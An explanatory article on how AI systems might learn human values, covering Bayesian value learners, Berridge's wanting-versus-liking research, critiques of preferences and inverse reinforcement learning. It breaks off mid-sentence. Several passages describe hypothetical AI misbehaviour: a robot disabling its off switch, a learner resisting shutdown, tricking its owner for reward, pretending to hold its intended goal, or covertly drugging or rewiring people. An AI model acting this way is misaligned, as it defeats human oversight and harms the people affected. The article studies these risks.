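# How AI systems could learn what people feel and want from behaviour and published research

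## Why designers want human feelings and preferences learned

Value learning is a family of methods in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system infers what people value from evidence and acts on its current estimate. The evidence may be people's choices, their words, changes in their faces and voices, or published research on human emotion. The alternative is hand-coding, in which designers write a goal or facts about human motivation directly into the system. Both belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to.

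*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) explains the appeal of learning human feelings and preferences through the example of a household robot that cleans, cooks and monitors the security system without supervision, but whose goal is slightly wrong. The robot has no malice and correctly infers that the family's pet is nutritious, but it does not recognise what the animal means to the family, so it serves the pet for dinner. The example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who told it about a cat in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016).

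The system lacks facts about affect (felt states such as emotions and moods) and preference (how the family would rank the possible outcomes). The family is attached to the animal, would grieve its death, and would rather go hungry for an evening than eat it. None of this can be inferred from a table of calories and protein. A rule against cooking cats and dogs would not be enough either, since the same family may eat one rabbit and keep another as a pet. Sarma and Hay point out that on a farm, one animal may be both companion and food. A designer would have to spell out the small differences in feeling that reverse the ranking of two otherwise similar acts.

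### How a value learner works

A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or act a number, used to represent what an agent is after. Where the numbers attach to whole outcomes, most writers call it a utility function. A designer who hand-codes a goal writes one such function and stops. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed giving the system many. His agent, in the words that the reference entry *Value Learning* quotes, starts with "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, which changes with what the agent observes. To score an act, the agent works out what the act would be worth under every function in the pool, weights each result by that function's probability and adds them up:

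value of an act = sum over all U in the pool of P(U, given the observations) × U(act)

*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes a system that is 3 per cent confident in one candidate function and 17 per cent confident in another. Its working goal is 0.03 times the first plus 0.17 times the second, and so on for every candidate.

A learner's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. To update them by Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A hypothesis becomes more probable when the evidence was more likely under it than under its rivals.

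As an example with invented figures, suppose the robot starts with a prior of 60 per cent that the family keeps the animal for food and 40 per cent that the family loves it as a companion. It then sees a child carry the animal off to bed, which has a probability of 0.05 if the animal is food and 0.8 if it is a companion. Under the rule, the robot multiplies each prior by the matching probability, which gives 0.03 and 0.32. Rescaling these to sum to 1 puts the companion hypothesis at about 91 per cent.

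In this example, cooking the animal is worth 10 points if it is food and −1,000 if it is a companion, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Telephoning the mother subtracts 1 point but leads to the right act either way. Before the bedtime scene, the expected score is −394 for cooking and 5 for telephoning, so the robot telephones. After the scene, it expects to gain less than 1 point from the answer, so it leaves the animal alone without calling. Russell wants roughly this behaviour. In a talk covered in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*, he described a robot that sees an empty fridge and a nearby cat and calls the mother to ask.

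Dewey offered his scheme as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour brings it the most reward. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with an owner who calls certain acts "friendly". A reinforcement learner would try to hear the word as often as possible, even by tricking the owner. A value learner would treat it as evidence of something it can't observe directly, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make that evidence less reliable.

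Russell has given the approach its best-known form, in three principles that he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

In these principles, a preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, which Russell distinguishes from what the person happens to choose. He wrote in Scientific American that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions do not always reflect their values. Behaviour is therefore imperfect evidence of the ranking. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* notes that the principles are advice to developers, not laws to install in a machine.

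### Human values resist writing down

Designers who favour learning human values over hand-coding them argue that these values are complex and conflicting, that a small error in a written goal does more harm as the system grows more powerful, and that a learner that starts uncertain can correct itself.

The claim about complexity has good support. Petersen repeats Bostrom's observation that philosophers do not agree on how to paraphrase happiness in other abstract words, let alone in operations that a computer could carry out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of someone whose mother is trapped in a building and who asks a genie to move her away from its centre. The genie throws her out of the building. If the wish also requires that she survive, she may still be horribly burned. Each added condition reveals something else that the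 wisher cared about but did not specify.

The main objection is that machines have since acquired this knowledge anyway. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 essay, cites GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, as evidence. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, generally did what users meant rather than what they literally said, and could tell good outcomes from bad almost as reliably as an average person. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reply that the hard part was always getting a system to act on human values, not getting it to know them. By analogy, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

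The reply is sound, but the objection still holds as a point about knowledge. GPT-4 supports the case for learning values rather than hand-coding them, because its grasp of common decency came from training on human text. The essay accepts that complexity of value is a reason to have an AI learn human values, but adds that it reveals little about how hard alignment is.

Conflict between values is harder to deal with, because it is a problem for a system that learns values as well as for a programmer who specifies them. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley draws on theorems from ethics about cases where several objectives matter and none reduces to the others. He concludes that an advanced AI should not have a utility function at all, which would rule out a learned one too. Sarma and Hay argue that some conflicts are shallower than they look. Two friends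 who disagree over Indian or Italian food may really want spice and noodles, and Thai food has both. This works when people disagree about means. Sarma and Hay suggest it might also work for deeper disagreements between cultures, but they offer no evidence that it does.

### Errors grow with power

Sarma and Hay argue that the same mistake in a robot's goal does more damage when the robot is more capable, because capability is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. Russell's standard example is a robot told only to fetch coffee. It has reason to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee when switched off. He also points to a similar mistake in social media today, where companies set their recommendation algorithms to maximise clicks. The algorithms learn to change users so that their clicks become more predictable, which may be feeding polarisation.

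Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small errors in an AI's values are so dangerous. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection, yet nobody regards every other person's values as a catastrophe. How closely an AI's values must match ours is therefore a matter of degree, and nobody knows how close is enough. She also objects to Yudkowsky's claim that value is "fragile". He argues that leaving one component, such as boredom, out of a goal might lead to one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose is not a human face either, but programs that learn faces from photographs almost never omit the nose. Children drawing from memory do omit it, and leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, made by a person writing down human values from memory.

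A reply in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups are very similar in outlook and temperament, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that even minor flaws can be a problem in a system that pursues long-term goals with extreme force, but denies that anyone needs to build such a system.

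So whether the premise holds depends on how hard a system pursues its goal, and Grace has the stronger argument for systems that pursue theirs less hard. Her argument also favours learning, since it implies that gross omissions are a risk of writing preferences down by hand. But it has two weaknesses. A program that generates faces produces more of what it saw in training, while a powerful system may create situations that no human example covers. Grace also accepts that training could accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goal and whose real goal could be almost anything.

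### Starting uncertain

A learner that knows it may be wrong about its goal has a reason to accept correction that a system with a fixed goal lacks. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formalized this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let a person veto it. The robot does not know U, the act's value to the person. Acting at once yields U, which may be negative, and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers, a rational person allows the act only when U is positive, so the robot gets U in those cases and 0 otherwise. On average, deferring is never worse than either alternative.

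The result holds only if the human is somewhat rational and the robot is uncertain. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved a version for robots that learn from a person's stated preferences between acts. The robot always stays under supervision if the person is fully rational, but with a person of limited rationality it does so only if it explicitly represents its own uncertainty, which rules out systems that produce a single best guess.

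Critics answer that the system's uncertainty may not last. With the invented figures above, the robot telephones the mother only while the probability that the animal is food lies between 10 and 99.9 per cent. Below that range it leaves the animal alone without asking, and above it, it cooks the animal without asking. MIRI's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues more generally that once a learner has absorbed all the evidence it can get, it behaves like a system with a fixed goal. A system that foresees this may resist being switched off before then, so that it can finish learning and act. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

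Arguably, a robot that has learned what people truly want no longer needs to ask them. Whether it can learn this depends on its prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible utility functions before seeing any evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a utility function that starts at probability zero stays there however much evidence comes in, so a learner can correct itself only within the range of possibilities its designers gave it. Russell acknowledges that his guarantee that such a robot will not leave people worse off holds only under assumptions about which reward functions the prior allows and how it is biased. Critics at MIRI agree that a prior which reliably led to true human values would reduce the problem to building a system around it, but they deny that anyone knows how to write one.

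### Facts, assumptions and goals

In many of these disputes, people treat three separate questions as one: where the facts about people come from, what a system must assume to interpret them, and what makes the system act on them.

Russell expects machines to learn human values from direct observation and from the vast written and filmed record of people doing things and others reacting.

Evidence of any kind needs interpreting, however. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. The act is the same in both cases, so an observer needs other information to tell them apart. Knowing that Ben hates anchovies, for example, makes a misread label the more likely explanation.

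A system with good facts and good assumptions can still act badly if it has the wrong goal. A robot whose goal was protein per meal could know exactly how much a family loves its cat and still cook it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares notes that a machine acts as programmed, and that the program may fit its makers' intentions badly. Bostrom's answer, as Petersen reports it, is to give the system a fixed goal whose content it doesn't know, such as realising whatever values are described in a sealed envelope. Learning then changes the system's beliefs about the goal but not the goal itself, though someone still has to specify what the envelope is.

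Every proposal hand-codes something, so designers must choose what to hand-code and how much. Dewey's designers choose the pool of possible utility functions and their starting probabilities. Russell's fix the objective and the assumption that behaviour reveals preference. Sarma and Hay would start the learner from emotional systems that humans share with other mammals, and Bill Hibbard proposed building in a recogniser of human happiness. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from innate human social drives, but describes the choice of code as an unsolved problem. Most of these schemes also assume that human preferences form a single objective whose authority does not change over time, an assumption that *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes in the field.

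## Preference, wanting, liking and approval

A value learner needs a definition of what it is trying to learn, and most designs take theirs from economics, where a preference is a ranking that shows in choice. Someone offered A and B prefers A, prefers B or ranks them equally. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a preference as a function that takes the state of the person and of the world and returns the person's decision between the options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent a person's choices if they meet certain consistency conditions, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

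This definition ignores what happens inside a person. That has worked well for economists, who can model what people buy without knowing why. Sotala argues that a value learner needs to know why. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that real people break the consistency conditions, but Sotala considers that far from the most serious problem. He objects that the definition hides inner conflict, ignores experience, cannot model how values change and does not extend to new cases.

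### What a record of choices leaves out

A drug addict may desire a drug and also desire not to desire it. Her choices show only the first desire. Sotala's other example of conflict is a test for young children called Less Is More. A child points at one of two trays, one holding five treats and the other two, and receives the treats on the tray she did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. A learner that trusted their choices would conclude that they prefer two treats to five. An economist could reply that the children made a mistake and really prefer five, but would need to know something about children beyond where they pointed.

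The economic definition handles changes in a person's values slightly better than Sotala allows. Because the function takes the person's state as an input, it can return one decision when she is twenty and another when she is fifty. But it can only record the change, and a learner would need to know what causes people's values to change in order to predict the next one.

Sotala's example of a new case comes from American law, which once gave landowners control of the air above their land to "an indefinite extent, upwards". Once aeroplanes existed, this meant that every transcontinental flight trespassed repeatedly. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed right because it did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. A learner that had only the information that people ranked unlimited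 ownership above limited ownership could not have reached that judgment, because it would have no information about why people wanted the airspace.

### Wanting without liking

The complaint about experience is based on laboratory work by Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan. In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Berridge, believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. If so, animals without dopamine should enjoy food less.

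To test this, he needed a sign of enjoyment other than how much an animal ate. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes his use of facial reactions to taste, which parents have always relied on with babies. A sweet taste makes infants lick their lips and move their mouths rhythmically, while a bitter one makes them gape and shake their heads. Rats make some of the same faces when an experimenter puts a solution into their mouths.

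Drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the rats' lip-licking. The researchers then injected a neurotoxin that destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that these rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet reacted normally to sugar in the mouth. They could still learn to dislike the taste, and a drug that makes food more palatable still increased their lip-licking. Conversely, when the researchers stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, rats wanted to eat much more but showed no extra signs of enjoying the food.

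Berridge concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", the pull of a reward and of the cues that predict it, and that "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward, depends on other brain systems. He uses quotation marks because he means reactions an observer can measure, whether or not the animal consciously feels anything. Theorists of emotion dispute whether such reactions count as emotions.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, made rats seek out pain. They altered neurons in the amygdala, a region that helps attach significance to rewards and threats, so that laser light would activate them. Each rat then entered a chamber containing a metal rod that shocked it at every touch, and the laser came on whenever the rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to light, touched the rod about three times on the first day, kicked bedding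 at it and later stayed at the other end of the chamber. Rats with responsive neurons touched it about 14 times a day and climbed over a barrier to reach it. With the laser off, they touched it less than a quarter as often. The light itself does not seem to have attracted them, since about 40 per cent of these rats would not work to switch it on, and they touched the rod nearly as often as the rest. An observer who considered only the rats' choices would conclude that they preferred being shocked.

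### The salt-deprived rats

Wanting can also change before an animal has any experience that would justify it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that learned to link one tone with a sugar solution and another with a solution three times as salty as sea water, which rats find disgusting. A third tone predicted nothing. At first, only the sugar tone made neurons fire strongly in the ventral pallidum, a region through which the brain's reward signals pass. Injections then depleted the rats' sodium overnight, a condition they had never experienced. When the team played the tones again, without letting the rats taste any salt, the salt tone set off at least as much firing as the sugar tone, while responses to the other two tones did not rise. In related experiments, sodium-deprived rats eagerly drank a bitter or sour liquid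 that they had once tasted mixed with salt, though it now contained none.

Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, call this wanting what was never liked. The rats wanted the intense salt before they had tasted it in that state, and they enjoyed it once they did.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by leaving the learned value of a cue alone and adding a term for the state of the body. In simplified form:

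wanting for a cue = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) is 1 when the body is as it was during learning, above 1 when a need has grown and below 1 when the need is satisfied. In one of their simulations, the salt cue has a learned value of about −1.3. When κ is 5, adding log κ (about 1.6) raises the total to about 0.3, and the cue becomes attractive. When a need strengthens or weakens a pull without reversing it, they multiply the learned value by κ instead.

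This experiment illustrates Sotala's complaint about new cases. A learner that had recorded every choice these rats ever made would have wrongly predicted that they would avoid the salt tone, because it also needed information about sodium.

Some motivation updates more slowly. The essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes thirsty rats that could work for either sugar water or food pellets. Only those that had already drunk the sugar water while thirsty worked much harder for it. So a change in the body can immediately alter how strongly a cue attracts an animal, but the animal may not deliberately work harder for a reward until it has learned the reward's value by trying it in that state.

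### How far the finding carries over to people

Unlike rats, people can rate how much they want something and how much they like it, and the two ratings can differ. Robinson and Berridge cite several studies in which suppressing dopamine reduced people's wanting for rewards, including drugs, without reducing their liking. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and patients who have grown apathetic towards sweets and milkshakes still give them normal pleasure ratings. Conversely, Berridge reports that 15 per cent or more of Parkinson's patients on newer drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping. The compulsions do not seem to bring extra pleasure, and they typically fade when doctors reduce the dose.

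People may want something without noticing it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to feel. The users said that both buttons delivered a placebo and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their choices revealed a want that a questionnaire would have missed, though the users would hardly have called it a value.

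The chemistry of wanting and liking carries over from rats to people less neatly than the psychology does. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* reports a placebo-controlled trial in which a drug that blocks opioid receptors reduced people's wanting, while a dopamine blocker had no robust effect. Researchers can now test wanting and liking in people much as they do in rats. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* describes a trial that gave 131 volunteers chocolate milk or gentle strokes on the forearm and recorded their ratings, how hard they squeezed a grip to earn the reward, and the activity of their facial muscles. A value learner needs only the distinction between wanting and liking, which does not depend on which chemical is responsible.

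### Three rankings instead of one

One proposal for value learners adds approving to wanting and liking. To approve of something is to endorse it on reflection because it fits one's goals or the person one wants to be. The three vary independently. Most people like, want and approve of being in love. Someone may like and approve of a hobby but rarely want to do it, and an addict may want a drug that she no longer enjoys and wishes she did not take.

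The learner estimates the ranking for liking from facial expressions, body language and questionnaires, the ranking for wanting from choices, and the ranking for approving from people's stated judgments. It then turns each ranking into a reward function over the same set of situations, puts the three functions on a common scale and combines them.

The proposal illustrates this with Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth. The scores below are invented.

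| Bob's situation | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees sugar and eats it | 8 | 9 | −8 |
| Sees sugar and resists | −4 | −8 | 6 |
| Never sees the sugar | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A learner that uses only the wanting score gives Bob the sugar, and so does one that averages the three scores. One that uses only the approval score would have him face the sugar and resist it. The proposal also includes a more cautious rule. If the lowest of the three scores is below −5, the learner uses that score. Otherwise, it uses the approval score if that is negative and the average if it is not. Under this rule, eating the sugar and resisting it both score −8, while never seeing it scores about 1.7, so an assistant would keep the biscuits in the cupboard.

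The same evidence about Bob therefore supports three different ways of treating him, depending on how his rankings are combined, which the evidence does not determine. One suggestion is to ask people how they would like their rankings combined. Their answers would be considered judgments, so approval would determine the combination.

### Four hard cases

Grief is unpleasant, but a widow may still refuse a pill that would end it. *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, an essay on how values arise from pleasant and unpleasant feeling, quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers on evidence that the painkiller Tylenol blunts grief as well as physical pain. A learner that maximised liking would have a reason to give her some secretly. Her disapproval would count against this, but the learner would not know from it what her grief is about. Sotala draws on appraisal theories, which hold that an emotion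 results from how a person evaluates an event. In these theories, people feel sad when they judge that something they value has gone for good, so the death of a parent and the birth of a child can both cause sadness if the person sees each as a loss. A learner should therefore infer from the widow's grief how much she valued her husband.

Horror films show how facial expressions can mislead about liking. A viewer screams and covers her eyes, which suggests dislike, although she bought the ticket and recommends the film to friends. The scheme's proponents find the same pattern (wanted and approved of, but not liked) in running just before the runner's high. Yet the viewer says she enjoyed herself, and she is probably right. Her face showed fear at one moment, but her enjoyment came from being frightened in safety for two hours. To judge liking, a learner would have to know what a feeling is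 directed at and how much of the experience to score.

Choice is an imperfect measure of wanting. Near the end of a painful marathon, a runner may have a strong urge to stop but keep going because she approves of finishing. An AI system that inferred wanting from her behaviour would conclude that she wanted to keep running. Carruthers notes that goals can produce behaviour without support from feelings. Soldiers may obey an order that they don't like, want or approve of.

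A friend may say he doesn't want help when he does. He may simply be polite, in which case his words are poor evidence of what he approves of, and he would welcome a second offer. Or he may long for help but sincerely believe that he ought to manage alone, in which case helping overrides his considered view. The three scores could be identical in both cases. Unlike a learner with a single measure, one with three can still detect the conflict and ask about it, although this friend has already given his answer once.

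### Values as concepts coloured by affect

Sotala's own definition starts from reinforcement learning, where reward is what an agent receives now and the value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from then on. A bakery door has value to a hungry person because it leads to food, even though the door itself is not rewarding. Sotala suggests that the brain groups situations that have led to reward under a common concept and gives that concept a pleasant or unpleasant affective colouring, which shifts with context. Under this definition, human values are concepts with such a colouring that people now care about for their own sake.

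Some evidence fits this account. Feelings spread from one idea to related ones, much as a reinforcement learner passes value back to the situations that lead to a reward. A person who fears snakes and turns down a trip to the zoo may come to dread any situation where someone might suggest one. In a survey of American adults, the feelings people associated with nuclear power predicted their support for it independently of their general worldview. Sotala bases his definition on liking because wanting without liking seems to him more like a compulsion than a value, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

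His value learner would first map a person's sources of reward, such as food, the avoidance of pain, pleasant emotions, moral intuitions, and perhaps needs for competence, autonomy and close relationships. It would then map the person's concepts and the affect attached to each, and use this map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it. It might have handled the aeroplane case if it had found that people valued land for things like privacy and a place to build, which a high-flying plane doesn't affect.

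This last step is dangerous because a learner could make any outcome rewarding by altering the person's brain. Sotala's safeguard, which brings approval back into a theory built on liking, is to judge the learner's own acts by the same values. The learner may not alter the brain if the person, judging by their present values, would not approve.

He also lists gaps in the framework. It is too vague to make new, testable predictions. It leaves out unemotional reasoning, so it would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. It takes little account of neuroscience, including the possibility that the brain has several reinforcement learning systems, and no account of sociology. It can represent an addict's wish to quit, as negative affect around the idea of being a drug user, but does not fully explain why she keeps taking the drug.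 His framework therefore still has trouble with inner conflict, which was his first complaint against preferences.

### Preferences as the wrong basic unit

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that it is a mistake to treat preferences as basic. Saying that someone prefers A to B may mean that she is disposed to choose A, enjoys A more, or judges A better all things considered. These correspond roughly to wanting, liking and approving, and none of them includes her reasons. People construct their preferences from reasons, using concepts such as beauty, health or honesty, which philosophers call "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. A system that learns only the resulting ranking is unlikely to rank new options in ways the person would endorse.

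Another problem is that utility functions give every outcome a number, so any two outcomes must either tie or one must be better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, even though they aren't tied. A slightly higher salary abroad would break a tie, but it might not settle her choice. Experiments suggest that people's preferences do have such gaps.

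The usual reward functions are even more limited, because they score each moment separately and add up the scores. For example, returning a book on Friday may matter only because of a promise made on Monday. A score for Friday's act does not reflect this unless the designers include the promise in their description of Friday.

As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. First, the person judges each option separately by each of several concepts, such as political freedom or material security. She then weighs these judgments against one another as far as she can, leaving options unranked where she cannot. Finally, she picks an act using the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. Language models could help supply the concepts, since they have learned from text how people use words like "helpful".

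*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives an example of what gets lost without such concepts. A user's desire for meaningful connection becomes "engagement metrics" in a recommender system, "daily active users" for the company that runs it and "quarterly revenue" in the market.

### How common the practice is

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) closely read 94 papers, selected from 576 that cite four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback. Of the 94, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent relied on maximising utility. Nine per cent based values on principles, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant.

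The sample partly explains these results, because papers that cite work on learning from preferences will tend to use preferences. The team also finds the figure for utility unsurprising, because the main training methods maximise a learned reward. The readers put their overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but their figures for the fifteen individual questions average about 70. Agreement was about 85 per cent on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, 75 per cent on whether it defined values, and 51 per cent on whether it treated values as static, so the finding about preferences is among the better supported.

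### Preferences as a workable target

Many researchers rely on preferences deliberately. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others, who call their approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as people can supply enough feedback. Smart and colleagues also quote Collin Burns and others, who wrote in 2023 that aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe doesn't require first solving the philosophy of human values.

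This defence is strong where a person can inspect the result. Someone who compares two summaries of an article draws on what she knows about good summaries, and the learner needs only her verdict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. The defence is weaker for outcomes that nobody has yet judged.

*Values, Valence, and Alignment* defends the idea of a preference ranking. It argues that most apparent inconsistencies disappear if the description of each situation includes how it came about, and if preferences cover only the situations a person actually considers. For example, someone who accepts two slices of cake and refuses a third is then not being inconsistent. The ranking would come from adding up the brain's signals of pleasantness and unpleasantness for each situation. Carruthers holds that these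 signals act as a common currency, which lets people compare options that would otherwise seem impossible to compare.

If he is right, the would-be emigrant can compare freedom with security after all. But a signal that leads her to board the plane does not show that she thinks the new country is better, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues were asking about her reasons. He also concedes that his model depends on neuroscience that has not yet been done, and that no brain could work out a complete ranking of possible worlds.

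The two camps are closer than their language suggests, because the three-stage model also produces a ranking, though an incomplete one. They differ over whether a learner should keep the reasons behind the ranking. The ranking may be enough for a system that grades summaries, but a household assistant that meets situations its owners never considered also needs the reasons. It would have to infer them from people's choices, which mix wanting, approval and error.

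## Inferring preferences from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the main method for inferring what people want from what they do. It reverses reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and searching for a reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had independently developed nearly the same mathematics to infer people's preferences from their choices over time.

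A system could also copy what people do, but this is reliable only in situations like those already observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had hardly varied, past purchases could not show directly what Danes would do under a lower one. Economists therefore estimated car buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax and used those estimates to compute the effects of untried rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions.

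The method has three steps:

1. List candidate reward functions and give each a prior probability.
2. Use a human model, the assumed link from a person's preferences and beliefs to what the person does, to work out how likely the observed act would be under each candidate.
3. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

The robot that watched a child carry the family pet to bed made the same update, but it was given the probabilities of 0.05 and 0.8. In inverse reinforcement learning, they come from a model of how people choose. A model in which people always choose the best option would not work here, because a single mistake would permanently reduce the true reward function's probability to zero.

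### The noisy-choice formula

Most researchers assume instead that people usually choose the better option and sometimes don't:

P(a) is proportional to exp(β × U(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, U(a) is the reward the candidate function gives it, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. To get probabilities, the learner computes exp(β × U) for every option and divides each result by the total. With two options, the odds of choosing a over b are exp(β × (U(a) − U(b))), so only the difference in reward matters.

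β measures how reliably the person chooses the option with more reward. When β is 0, every option is equally likely. If one option is worth 1 more than the other, the person chooses it 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when β is 3. As β grows without limit, the person always chooses the better option. Doubling β and halving every reward gives exactly the same predictions, so researchers often fix β in advance and measure rewards relative to it.

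There are two ways to understand the noise. Rawat and Rust assume that people always choose what is best for them, but that observers can't see everything that matters to them, such as a passing mood. If these hidden influences follow a certain probability distribution, the formula follows exactly, and β is larger when the influences are weaker. Many machine-learning researchers instead treat the noise as error. An assistant that does the same might correct someone who occasionally departs from her usual order, but on Rawat and Rust's reading it should leave her alone.

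When an act has later consequences, U(a) must also include the reward the person can expect from everything that follows. The learner then has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function, which takes a lot of computation. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, Google inferred route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

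### Cake or fruit

Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit on 8 of 10 evenings, and β is 1. A learner might first compare two reward functions, one in which cake is worth 1 more than fruit and one in which it is worth 1 less. The probability of choosing cake is 0.73 under the first and 0.27 under the second, a ratio of e. Each choice of cake therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first function by e, and each choice of fruit divides them by e. Together, the ten choices multiply the odds by e⁶, or about 403.

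The learner can also consider every possible difference in reward. The best fit is the one that predicts cake 80 per cent of the time:

exp(difference) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so difference = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

In this plain model, cake is worth about 1.39 more than fruit. Ten evenings are too few to estimate this difference precisely, since the same choices would be only about seven times less likely if she valued the two equally.

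Now suppose the learner uses a different human model. Having cake in front of her adds a temptation of 2 at the moment of choice, which plays no part in how she ranks the two desserts otherwise. The sum becomes:

exp(difference + 2) = 4, so difference = ln 4 − 2 ≈ −0.61

Under the temptation model, the same ten evenings imply that she prefers fruit by about 0.61. Both models predict that she will choose cake 80 per cent of the time, so more evenings like these would not show which is right. But an assistant using the plain model would buy cake, while one using the temptation model would buy fruit.

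Evidence from another setting can help. Suppose she also does the shopping, feels no temptation when choosing desserts days in advance, and buys fruit on 7 trips out of 10.

| | Plain model | Temptation model |
|---|---|---|
| Cake's reward minus fruit's | 1.39 | −0.61 |
| Probability of cake in the evening | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of fruit when shopping | 0.20 | 0.649 |
| Probability of the ten shopping choices | 0.2⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.0000066 | 0.649⁷ × 0.351³ ≈ 0.0021 |

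The shopping choices are about 320 times as likely under the temptation model as under the plain model. A learner that started with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the plain model would now have odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the temptation model.

Both figures come from keeping each model's preference fixed at the value inferred from the evenings alone. If the learner instead refits both models to all twenty choices, the best fit has cake worth 0.20 more under the plain model and fruit worth 0.75 more under the temptation model. The twenty choices together are only about 14 times as likely under the temptation model as under the plain model, so the learner that started out favouring the plain model by 10 to 1 would end up favouring the temptation model by only 1.4 to 1.

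The larger weakness is the assumption about shopping. She may simply enjoy cake more in the evening, or the shop may sell poor cakes. Her twenty choices cannot rule out either explanation, and theorists have proved that the problem is general.

### Ignorant and inconsistent agents

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied this idea to people who plan several steps ahead. They objected that the usual methods treat human mistakes as random when many are systematic. Their example is a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict that person's smoking very well without identifying what they value.

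They modelled two ways in which people depart from ideal planning. One is having false or uncertain beliefs. The other is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that:

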